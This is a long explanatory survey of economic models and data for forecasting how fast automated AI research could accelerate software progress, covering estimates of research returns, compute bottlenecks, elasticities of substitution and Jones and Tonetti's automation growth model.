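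Small changes to the adjustments move the median across the threshold or close to it. Without the two upward adjustments, the remaining steps give about 0.4. Using 1.7 instead of 2 in the first step gives a median of 1.0, and using 2.5 gives 1.5. The correction for hardware scale is based on image recognition, where the ratio is 9/16, or 0.56. Gundlach's figures allow a rough version for language models, the ratio of the logarithms of 1.5 and 2.5, which is 0.44 and would give a median of about 0.9.

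### Where λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 come from

Li and colleagues took their values of λ and β, which give r = 1.39, from the working paper on automated AI research that Chan and 21 co-authors published in September 2026. Li and colleagues say the working paper builds on Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, so those estimates are probably the source of both values.

A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the flow of new ideas by 2.6. This contradicts the usual assumption that researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call a λ above 1 unrealistic. They attribute the estimate to a lack of data, which makes it impossible to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio of the two is still usable.

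Forethought's central values are very different from those of Chan and co-authors. Davidson and Houlden assume λ = 0.6 and halve it to 0.3, because they attribute half of software progress to labour and half to compute for experiments. With β = 0.25, this gives r = 1.2. The two estimates of r are fairly close, but the feedback exponent ε is 0.39 for Chan and co-authors and only 0.05 for Forethought.

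That makes twelve numerical estimates of r for software: five from Epoch AI, four from Ho and Whitfill, and one each from Cunningham and colleagues, Forethought, and Chan and co-authors. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models based on the number of papers is clearly above 1. The other eleven are not clearly above or below it. The estimates also aren't independent. Forethought adjusts an existing estimate for image recognition, Ho and Whitfill use Epoch AI's statistical method, and Davidson and Eth are among Chan's co-authors. So their agreement that r is somewhere near 1 is weaker evidence than twelve independent measurements would be.

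### Flawed data and a flawed model

Ho and Whitfill doubt their own estimates. They argue that nobody has properly measured the research behind language models, because ideas move between fields. For example, the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, uses "residual connections", which were heavily inspired by work on computer vision. A count of papers on language processing would leave out that work, but adding all vision papers would include much research that never helped language models.

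Counting only the staff and compute of AI companies has the same defect, since it omits universities. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies have, so including it would probably reduce the growth of total effort and raise the estimate of r. But the correction may be small, because ideas from outside the leading labs might not work at the scale of their models. On the output side, Ho and Whitfill had to assume that efficiency improved at a constant rate, and they consider the evidence for this weak.

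Their objections to the model would remain even with perfect data. Jones wrote the idea production function for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year. In a software intelligence explosion, effort would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that an infinite number of them would make infinite progress in five minutes. In practice, they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an alternative in which extra research effort is a poor substitute for better existing software, so a sudden increase in researchers achieves much less, but the parameters of his model are even harder to estimate.

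Like Ord, Ho and Whitfill object that most of these models make AI researchers more numerous but not more intelligent. They point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably change very little. They don't know whether correcting for this would raise or lower r. Greater intelligence might be extremely valuable in research, which would raise r. But if output is defined as intelligence instead of efficiency, it has probably grown more slowly, which would lower r.

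They disagree with Forethought most sharply about the effect of fixed compute. They give compute two thirds of the weight in research effort, so only the remaining third responds when AI labour grows and compute doesn't. In a Cobb-Douglas version of their model, this divides every estimate of r by three and puts all of them below 1. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter for the same reason. Multiplying by one third instead of three quarters would lower their final median from 1.2 to about 0.5.

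### Experiments instead of more statistics

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data and should now run experiments. One experiment could measure how much software progress comes from better training data. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of it does. If he is right, an explosion is somewhat less likely, because new algorithms alone would achieve less. But AI systems could also improve the training data, for example by filtering it or by building practice environments for reinforcement learning, so an explosion would still be possible.

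Another proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. This would remove a problem in historical data, where the labs with the most compute also tend to have the most researchers. Ho and Whitfill also want to test how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones. If they usually work, researchers with little compute could still make progress at the frontier. But a convincing test needs a training run as large as those of the leading labs, which very few organisations can afford.

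Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper alternatives. A lab could run the randomised experiment with AI agents instead of human researchers, or it could ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both. The managers' answers would be opinions, but managers make such trade-offs all the time.

An experiment by METR in July 2026 comes close to what Ho and Whitfill asked for. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that human contributors have been optimising in a public contest. Based on interviews with contributors, METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agents' first improvements cost less per 1% gain, but their returns diminished much faster than those of human labour, and progress more or less stopped after a few thousand dollars per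 run.

This suggests that adding more work from the same AI system quickly stops helping, so λ may be low for current agents. But the curve comes from a single run on one small model, and it doesn't measure what happens when the agents themselves improve. To measure that, METR would have to repeat the test with successive generations of AI and check whether each one gets further than the last before its progress stops.

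## How is an estimated return turned into a forecast of speed?

An estimate of r isn't enough to forecast speed. Forecasters have data for some of the other inputs their models need and must rely on judgement for the rest. Tom Davidson, alone or with co-authors, has built three models that give a speed or a date. Two models from autumn 2026 rely more on data, but they only test whether progress would accelerate.

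### A jump, a return and a ceiling

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which the funder Open Philanthropy published in 2023, covers research on software and hardware, growing spending on compute, and the period in which AI can do only part of the work. To model that period, Davidson had to decide how well automated tasks can substitute for those that still need people. He set this elasticity of substitution at 0.67, low enough that the unautomated tasks limit total output. Tadepalli points out that nobody has estimated this number for AI research, so modellers borrow it from studies of capital and labour in the wider economy.

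The model that Davidson and Thomas Houlden built for Forethought in 2025 leaves out hardware, spending and partial automation. It starts when an AI company automates all its research. From then on, compute stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review. The company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, so it has 900 times as much research labour. This starting point is partly arbitrary. With weaker AI systems, the explosion would begin slowly, and with stronger ones, much of it would have happened before the simulation starts.

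The simulation moves forward one doubling of software at a time:

1. Divide the recent doubling time of software, which Davidson and Houlden put at three months, by the initial speed-up from automation.
2. Double the level of software and move the clock forward by the current doubling time.
3. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)).
4. Subtract a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero at the limits of software. Return to step 2.

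Here p is λ multiplied by labour's share of research effort, with a central value of 0.3. The factor in step 3 is the single-equation model's 2^(−ε), written in terms of r. Each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before at r = 1.2, 14% less at r = 3.6 (the top of Forethought's range), and 37% more at r = 0.4 (the bottom).

The initial speed-up is new to this model, and Davidson and Houlden collected several estimates of it:

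| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Ask five AI researchers for the total gain | 10 |
| Ask the same researchers about each source of gain separately | 28 |
| Ask researchers how much slower they would be with a tenth of the compute | 21 |
| Add up specific gains, for AI that matches the best human programmers | 5 |
| Add up specific gains, for AI that matches the best human researchers | 417 |
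| Simple economic model | 15 |

The last figure shows how more copies and faster thinking differ. When labour contributes half of research effort, thinking 30 times as fast multiplies progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because they duplicate some of each other's work. Together, the two changes multiply progress by 15.

Davidson and Houlden chose a range from 2 to 32 with a median of 8, which is below most of these estimates. One reason for caution is that less capable AI systems would have made the easiest discoveries before full automation.

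Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance to the limits of software by comparing AI training with human learning. A human brain performs an estimated 10^24 operations while growing up and learning a profession. If training the first fully automated researchers takes 10^28, it is four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Human learning is probably far from optimal too. A brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data over 30 years, whereas a well-known rule for language models is to use 20 pieces of data per connection. People also spend much of their time on things unrelated to AI research. Davidson and Houlden put the total distance at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude and admit that this involves a fair amount of guesswork.

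They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws the inputs at random from their ranges many times and records how often each outcome occurs.

| AI progress, measured at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

These are years of overall AI progress, from better software and more compute together. The model assumes that each has recently contributed half, so to gain three years of progress in one year, software has to improve six times as fast as it recently did.

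The median jump of 8 already exceeds that. A year of software progress at eight times its recent pace would bring four years of AI progress, even without accelerating further. The estimated return, r, adds little by comparison. At the median, r starts at 1.2 and falls steadily towards zero, so it drops below 1 after only a sixth of the doublings that software has left. If the limits are 80 doublings away, progress speeds up from eight to about ten times the recent pace and then slows.

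The jump also affects the result more than any other input. If r stays at 1, a jump of 2 gives one year of AI progress per year and a jump of 32 gives 16 years, provided software doesn't reach its limits first. For ten years of progress to happen in one year, software would have to improve at an average of 20 times its recent pace. Forethought considers this possible but unlikely, because the limits would have to be more than ten orders of magnitude away and r would have to stay favourable until software got close to them.

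Davidson and Houlden anticipate the objection that their output mostly reflects their judgement. They list "garbage in, garbage out" among the model's limitations and put little faith in the specific numbers. Drawing inputs thousands of times doesn't make the input ranges better supported, and the most influential range is based largely on the opinions of a handful of researchers. The 60% is what the two modellers believe, given their assumptions.

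Forethought does stand by a rougher conclusion, that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be 3 times as fast as now and possibly 10 times, but not 30 times without a new paradigm. Thirty years of progress at the recent pace would need about 30 orders of magnitude of improvement, far beyond its upper limit of 16. The conclusion also holds in a version of the model where developers use some of their gains to shorten training runs, and in another where automation arrives gradually. But it depends on Forethought's guess about the limits of improvement. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude, or about a year of AI progress at the recent pace. The scenario *AI 2027* (2025) projects faster progress, roughly six years' worth in eight months. Forethought's model gives a 20% chance of something faster than that, by its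 own rough conversion.

### Sectors that improve each other

Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. A model of software alone leaves out this feedback. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek model an economy in which several sectors do research and improve each other. Growth in the whole economy can accelerate even if no sector reaches the threshold by itself.

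A feedback matrix collects the connections within and between sectors. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, each entry measures the percentage rise in one sector's flow of improvements when the level of technology in the same or another sector is 1% higher. Progress accelerates by itself if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue exceeds 1.

Suppose that 1% better software raises the flow of software improvements by 0.5%, and that hardware affects itself in the same way. On its own, each technology's growth slows, because the flow of improvements rises by a smaller percentage than the level of technology. Now suppose that 1% better software also raises the flow of hardware improvements by 0.6%, and that better hardware does the same for software. When both technologies are 1% better, each flow rises by 1.1%, so both growth rates go up. The matrix of these four effects has a dominant eigenvalue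 of 1.1.

Even if the two links differ in strength, both flows rise by the same multiple of their levels for one mix of improvements. That multiple is the dominant eigenvalue, which in this example equals 0.5 plus the square root of the product of the two links' strengths.

| Effect of software on hardware research | Effect of hardware on software research | Dominant eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.10 |
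| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| 3.0 | 0.1 | 1.05 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0.50 |

A strong link in one direction cannot produce self-sustaining acceleration without a link back, but if it is strong enough, the link back can be weak. This may help explain why, in a simulation by Davidson and three co-authors, full automation of software research plus 5% automation elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years.

The six-year result depends on the automation shares in that simulation, which are scenario assumptions. Some other inputs are also less firmly based on data than they look. Tadepalli notes that the 110% annual growth in the number of software researchers comes from the calibration itself, while headcount at AI laboratories has grown by roughly 140% a year since ChatGPT. On a steady path, using the measured rate would lower the returns to software research by about 15%.

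### One more point of capability

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partly automated research is already enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. They follow an improvement around the loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Each step has a strength, and progress accelerates if the product exceeds 1:

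returns to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that Epoch AI built from many benchmarks. If capability is defined as the exponential of the index, Epoch AI's work on how scores rise with training compute gives a value of about 6.5 for the last factor. Doubling algorithmic efficiency then adds about 4.5 points, and gaining one point requires an efficiency increase of about 15%, because 1/6.5 is 0.154.

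The first factor is the returns to research, r, which they put at 1. At that value, a 15% increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% better, which is just enough to raise capability by one point. So progress sustains itself only if each point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

The actual figure has been around 9% since the launch of coding agents, according to a rough calculation from reported productivity gains among AI engineers. The strength of the whole loop is therefore 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or just under 0.6. By this estimate, AI progress would slow if staff and compute stopped growing.

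A loop below the threshold still adds speed. Suppose growth in staff and compute would improve algorithms by 1% without any feedback. At a strength of 0.585, this improvement adds enough research effort for another 0.585%, which leads to a further 0.34%, and so on, for a total of 2.4%. On a steady path, algorithms would improve 2.4 times as fast as without the loop, for as long as the outside inputs kept growing. The condition does not indicate how long the economy takes to reach that path.

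All three factors are uncertain enough to change the conclusion. With an r of 1.7, a productivity gain of 9% per point would be enough, and some published growth rates for software imply a higher r. The value of 6.5 describes the effect of more training compute. It applies to better algorithms only if they're equivalent to more compute at every scale. Gundlach's work on gains that depend on scale contradicts that assumption.

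The 9% is the weakest of the three numbers. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview gives a figure of roughly 4 times. If models gained the same number of points in each case, the return per point would be proportional to the logarithm of the productivity gain, so the highest figure would imply a return four times that of the lowest. The return only has to rise by a factor of 1.7 to get from 9% to the threshold. It's also unclear how far engineers' own productivity reflects research as a whole, since total effort depends on experiments and on work that AI does unsupervised.

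Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to calculate the response of effort to capability, using a laboratory's budget. The response equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems, multiplied by γ, a measure of how valuable more capable AI is compared with more copies. Existing estimates imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. For the response to be 9%, running AI systems would have to take up 30 to 60% of research spending, but Cunningham and colleagues think the share is still low. At a share of 10%, the response is 1.5 to 3%, and the strength of the loop is only 0.1 to 0.2.

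This suggests that 9% may be much too high. But the budget method assumes that spending already reflects what AI is worth, which is doubtful while use of coding assistants grows as fast as it has at OpenAI. The estimate of γ also combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

The return also seems to be rising. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, but the surveys also suggest a rise. A loop that is below the threshold today could therefore cross it later, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule this out for the near future.

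They also derive a condition that includes the revenue from more capable AI, which pays for more training compute, data and experiments. The effects of this spending add to the strength of the core loop, and the total has to exceed 1. With their values, if data is ignored and compute gets two thirds of the weight in research effort, as in Ho and Whitfill, each point of capability would have to raise spending on compute by about 4% to supply the missing 0.4.

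This seems possible for a single company, since AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. However, investors pay for most of their spending, so current revenue doesn't limit it. For the economy as a whole, the link is still hard to see. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Economic feedback would also be slower, and Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their main calibration.

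### From the length of tasks to the share of research

A single measure of capability does not distinguish between doing a task with less compute and being able to do it at all. Tadepalli separates the two in a model published in October 2026. He defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as the amount of work a unit of compute produces on those tasks. The model holds compute and the number of human researchers fixed.

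Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly for progress to accelerate. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people increasingly hold up research. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of AI labour is spread over more tasks. Efficiency and capability each have their own returns to research, and the lower of the two determines what happens in the long run.

The efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. In natural logarithms, efficiency has grown by 0.92 a year and research staff by 0.86, so the returns are 1.07. Most earlier estimates of r use training efficiency, but Tadepalli gives half the weight to a measure of running costs.

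Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a complete list of research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. He infers the growth of capability from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled every 131 days.

To convert a longer horizon into a share of research, he needs to know how work is distributed across tasks of different lengths. He assumes that beyond a few hours the distribution is Pareto, so each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the work people still do. With his central estimate, that fraction is 60%. If people still did half of all research, one doubling would reduce their share to 20% and a second to 8%.

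Written out, the capability returns are

r_C = k · s · g_h / ((1 − σ) · g_R)

The time horizon grows at rate g_h and research staff at rate g_R. Software accounts for a share s of horizon growth, and k describes how quickly long tasks become rare. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, appears because human-only tasks are a smaller obstacle when other work can more easily replace them.

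| Input | Baseline | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | Four published estimates, weighted by judgement |
| Annual growth in research staff, g_R | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | Headcount at AI companies |
| Annual growth in time horizon, g_h | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | METR's measurements since 2023 |
| Software's share of horizon growth, s | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | Estimated split between algorithms and compute |
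| Tail of task lengths, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | Human completion times for METR's tasks |
| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | Models of AI in the wider economy |

At the baseline values, the capability returns are 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. In 200,000 random draws from the ranges, the capability and efficiency returns both exceed 1 in 49% of cases. Only the capability returns exceed 1 in 37%, only the efficiency returns in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. It depends on the ranges he chose to span the published evidence, and Forethought's percentages depend on chosen ranges in much the same way.

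He is more confident in the finding that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, because it has the lower returns in 80% of draws. The growth rate of efficiency is also the most important input. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%.

His four estimates of efficiency growth range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. The lowest counts only gains in training efficiency that don't depend on scale. Leaving it out and keeping the relative weights of the others raises the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 1.26. If compute for experiments counts as research effort alongside staff, effort has grown by 1.15 a year and the efficiency returns fall to 0.8.

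The capability estimate depends on only 15 tasks that took people longer than four hours. Including every task that took more than an hour gives a k of 0.52, which lowers the capability returns to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike much real research, so the horizon may overstate how much of a researcher's job AI can take over.

The model leaves out some possible forms of takeoff, and it doesn't include compute for experiments as a potential bottleneck. It never reaches full automation, and AI that chose research directions better than any human would count only as a gain in efficiency on that task.

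Even taken at face value, returns of 1.07 imply a very gentle acceleration. In the model's long run, each 1% increase in cumulative research, adjusted for duplication, raises the growth rate of technology by only 0.07%, and a tenfold increase would raise it by about 17%. Tadepalli doesn't turn this into a date, because the ratios he estimates don't determine the initial pace of the process.

The table shows how far each of the five models depends on data.

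| Model | From data | From judgement or assumption | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Substitution between capital and labour | That AI research tasks behave similarly | Speed of takeoff, including hardware and spending |
| Forethought (2025) | Raw estimate of r from image recognition | Adjustments to r, initial jump, distance to limits | About 60% chance of three years' progress within one year |
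| Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) | Growth of AI research staff, in part | Share of research automated in each sector | Singularity within six years in one scenario |
| Cunningham and colleagues (2026) | Growth rates, benchmark scores, reported productivity gains | That better algorithms are equivalent to more compute | Loop strength of about 0.6, with a threshold of 1 |
| Tadepalli (2026) | Efficiency, staff, time horizons, task lengths | Weights on efficiency estimates, substitution between tasks | Both conditions met in 49% of draws |

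## How much could compute and unautomated tasks slow the acceleration?

AI labour could multiply within months, but chips take longer to make and some tasks may still need people. How much this slows progress depends on how easily the plentiful input can replace the scarce one, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, the scarce input limits output however abundant the other becomes. Estimates of σ for AI laboratories range from about zero to 2.6. For the whole economy, most estimates are below 1, and growth accelerates slowly in models that use them while people still do some essential tasks.

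### What fixed compute does to research effort

Suppose research effort E combines compute for experiments, K, with cognitive labour, L, which can come from people or AI. A production function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) has the form

E = (γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ is the weight on compute. If K and L both start at 1, γ is also compute's share of the research budget, provided the laboratory spends its money where it helps most. At σ = 0.5 all the exponents are −1, and the formula becomes

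E = 1 / (γ/K + (1−γ)/L)

With equal weights and fixed compute, research effort starts at 1. Ten times as much AI labour raises it to 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. As AI labour grows without limit, the second term shrinks towards zero and research effort approaches its maximum of 2.

The table repeats this calculation for other values of σ, again with equal weights and fixed compute. Research effort starts at 1 in every row.

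| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no limit |

So it isn't enough to know that σ is below 1. At 0.9 there is still a limit, but it is so high that software might reach its own limits first.

The case σ = 1 is the Cobb-Douglas function, E = K^γ · L^(1−γ). Here AI labour never stops helping, but 1% more of it raises research effort by only (1−γ)%. With fixed compute, the condition for acceleration changes from r > 1 to

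(1−γ) · r > 1

If r is 1.2 and labour's share is one half, their product is 0.6, which is below 1, so progress slows down. At that share, r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. This correction applies when r describes labour and compute growing together. Forethought's median of 1.2 already includes a smaller allowance for fixed compute, so halving it would double-count that constraint.

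Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for software to accelerate in each range of σ. When σ is above 1, the condition is λ > β, the same as if compute didn't matter. When σ is below 1, research effort approaches its ceiling and the feedback through λ disappears, so software accelerates only if β is negative, meaning ideas get easier to find. But with a negative β, a constant number of human researchers would already have produced an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

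Software growth can still speed up for a short time if research effort has a ceiling. If AI multiplies research effort by M and effort then stays constant, growth falls back to its old rate once software has improved by a factor of M^r, which is 2.3 when M = 2 and r = 1.2. With those values, if software had been tripling every year and λ is 1, the speedup lasts less than seven months.

### Opposite estimates from the same laboratories

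Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how much compute per researcher OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. If compute can easily replace labour, the companies should have used far more compute per researcher as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers. In the CES model, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute raises compute per researcher by σ%, so σ is the slope in a regression of log compute per researcher on the log of that relative wage.

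Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Headcounts came from the data firm PitchBook, and compute prices from rental rates for the chips each company was probably using. Wages for DeepMind and the early OpenAI came from financial statements, and most of the rest from job postings and salary websites. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu estimated it as a third of Epoch AI's figures for training compute, because a news report had put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training.

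This baseline version gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute and labour would then be good substitutes, and fixed compute would not prevent an explosion.

The second version counts experiments instead of compute. As the leading models grow, an experiment of nearly the same size needs more chips. The relevant input may therefore be the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. To estimate this version, Whitfill and Wu added training compute to the regression, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

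The two versions give different results because they use different prices. A unit of computing became cheaper relative to wages while labour's share of spending fell, which happens when compute replaces labour. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If companies spend a growing share of their budget on something that is getting more expensive, they can't easily replace it with labour.

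| Data or method | σ, compute and labour | σ, experiments and labour |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar across these checks, which is fair for the experiments column. In the compute column, using only data from 2020 onwards gives a standard error of 0.67, so σ could easily be below 1. Using different compute prices gives an estimate for σ of 0.89, close enough to 1 that, with equal weights, unlimited labour could still raise research effort more than 300-fold.

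Neither version is convincing. Dividing every company's training compute by three makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, even though that number is one of the two inputs in the second version. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed. The one-third ratio is also in doubt, since the OpenAI estimate mentioned earlier has experiments using nine times as much compute as final training runs. The headcounts include people who do no research. Compute, wages and model size also rose together, so a regression with 27 observations can hardly separate their effects.

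The baseline has the better data. But if it were correct, adding training compute should not have changed the estimate of σ, which instead fell sharply. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two estimates, and hope to run randomised trials. Ho and Whitfill's calculation with compute at two thirds of research effort uses σ = 1, which lies between the two estimates.

### Can AI researchers make do with smaller experiments?

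More and better researchers might get more out of the same chips. They could choose and design experiments more carefully, and test ideas on small models before large ones. Sceptics reply that a laboratory eventually has to test an idea at full scale, however much thought went into it.

Whitfill and Wu include this possibility as a factor x, the number of useful experiments that can be run with the compute for one full-scale training run. If researchers can learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. A constant x doesn't change the condition for an explosion or the estimate of σ. A single improvement in x raises the ceiling on research effort once. Better algorithms don't raise the number of near-frontier experiments, because they improve the leading models as much as the experimental ones.

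To get past the ceiling, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. Suppose x rises in proportion to A^m, where A is software efficiency and m is below 1. With σ below 1, the number of experiments is then the scarce input, research effort grows like A^m, and progress accelerates if

m · r > 1

With r = 1.2, m must exceed 0.83, which means each doubling of software efficiency would have to let researchers shrink their experiments by about 44% without learning less from them.

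Nobody has measured m. Gundlach's finding about scale-dependent gains suggests m may be low, but it could be higher once compute becomes the scarce input and laboratories have more reason to make small experiments work.

### How much past growth came from automation?

Over a longer period, companies can build more chips, so tasks that still need people become the main obstacle. In his essay on AI and the economic future, Jones observes that we each have 100 million times more transistors on our desks than people had in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix in an instant, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

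*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) turns this into a quantitative model. Production requires a fixed set of tasks, such as tilling the soil, and σ now measures how easily one task can replace another. Within each task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A new invention counts as a better way to do an old task.

The March 2026 version sets σ at 0.3. Studies of capital and labour mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, and σ should be lower because firms can also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks. The income share of computers also suggests a σ below 1, since it fell from about 4.3% of private business income around 2000 to 3.0% while computing power grew enormously. In AI laboratories, however, compute took a larger share of spending as it got cheaper, so a σ from the wider economy may not apply to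 AI research.

When a firm hands a task to a machine, it gains nothing at first, because it switches at the point where the two cost the same. The gain comes in later years, as the machine keeps improving and a person would not have. TFP growth therefore has two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + s · (m − p)

where m and p are the annual productivity growth of machines and people at their tasks, and s is capital's share of income. The baseline contains p and all sources of growth other than automation.

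For American private business from 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti proceed in three steps:

1. Labour productivity, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. Part of this growth came from automation, which concentrates people on fewer tasks.
2. Each year machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. With σ = 0.3, this accounts for 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 points. The baseline is what remains, −0.1.
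3. TFP grew by 1.2% a year, so improving machines contributed 1.3 points. Capital's share averaged 35%, so machines must have improved 3.6 points a year faster than people, before rounding.

The baseline is at most −0.1, and the gap is at least 3.6 points. Both bounds depend on the assumption that firms automate tasks with high labour costs first.

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. Machines would have kept improving, but only at tasks that made up a shrinking share of total costs, and at least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. If automation had instead stopped in 1987, the loss would have been at least 20% in the computer industry, 50% in retail and software, and 57% in motor vehicles. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February talk by the two economists, puts automation's share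 of past growth at around half. The estimate depends on how many years of later machine improvement one attributes to the initial automation of a task.

The weakest input is the automation rate. No statistical office records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list each sector's essential tasks and judge how far each had been automated at various dates. For private business, the automated share rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They call the measurement "heroic" and plan to refine it. If the true rate were half of ChatGPT's, the gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the baseline could account for almost all of TFP growth. The claim that automation drove past growth therefore depends on ChatGPT's estimate being off by much less than a factor of two.

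### What unlimited software would add

The same production function gives the value of infinite productivity at some of the tasks. If those tasks now account for a share s of all costs, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. With σ = 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. Jones still used this figure in his May 2026 talk, although the gain is 0.9% with σ = 0.3.

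Cognitive labour is a much larger part of the economy. If it accounts for half of all wages, or a third of GDP, infinite productivity at cognitive tasks raises output by 50% with σ = 0.5 and by 19% with σ = 0.3. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), the published version of Jones's essay also gives a 19% gain, but from machines replacing half of all inputs. The formula gives that result with σ = 0.2.

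These are one-time gains in the level of output, and the calculation excludes any effect on research. It also assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were as good at them as the people already there, labour on those tasks would double, and with σ = 0.3 the gain from automating cognitive work would rise from 19% to about 48%. The 2% figure is the cost of tasks that software does today, so it can't describe AI that takes over work people now do.

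### Simulated growth to 2060 and beyond

Jones and Tonetti include research in their model by letting new ideas improve machines quickly and people slowly. Producing ideas takes a share of total output, so automating the economy also automates research. They take λ = 1 and β = 3 from Bloom and colleagues.

In one simulation, machines keep improving at the historical pace of private business, 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. The results have changed as Jones and Tonetti revised the model, starting with slides from January 2026 (Jones and Tonetti, *Past Automation and Future AI*).

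| Version | σ | Historical pace continues | Computer industry's pace everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 0.5 | Output 4% above trend in 2040, 19% in 2060 | No such scenario |
| March 2026 | 0.3 | Income 13% above trend in 2060, growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 | Growth of 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040 |
| Mid-2026 | 0.2 | Growth rates about 0.1 points higher than in March | Growth of 13% by 2040 |

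The σ of 0.2 and the date for 13% growth come from Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post about a later version of the paper. The charts in Jones's May talk show the same 13% growth.

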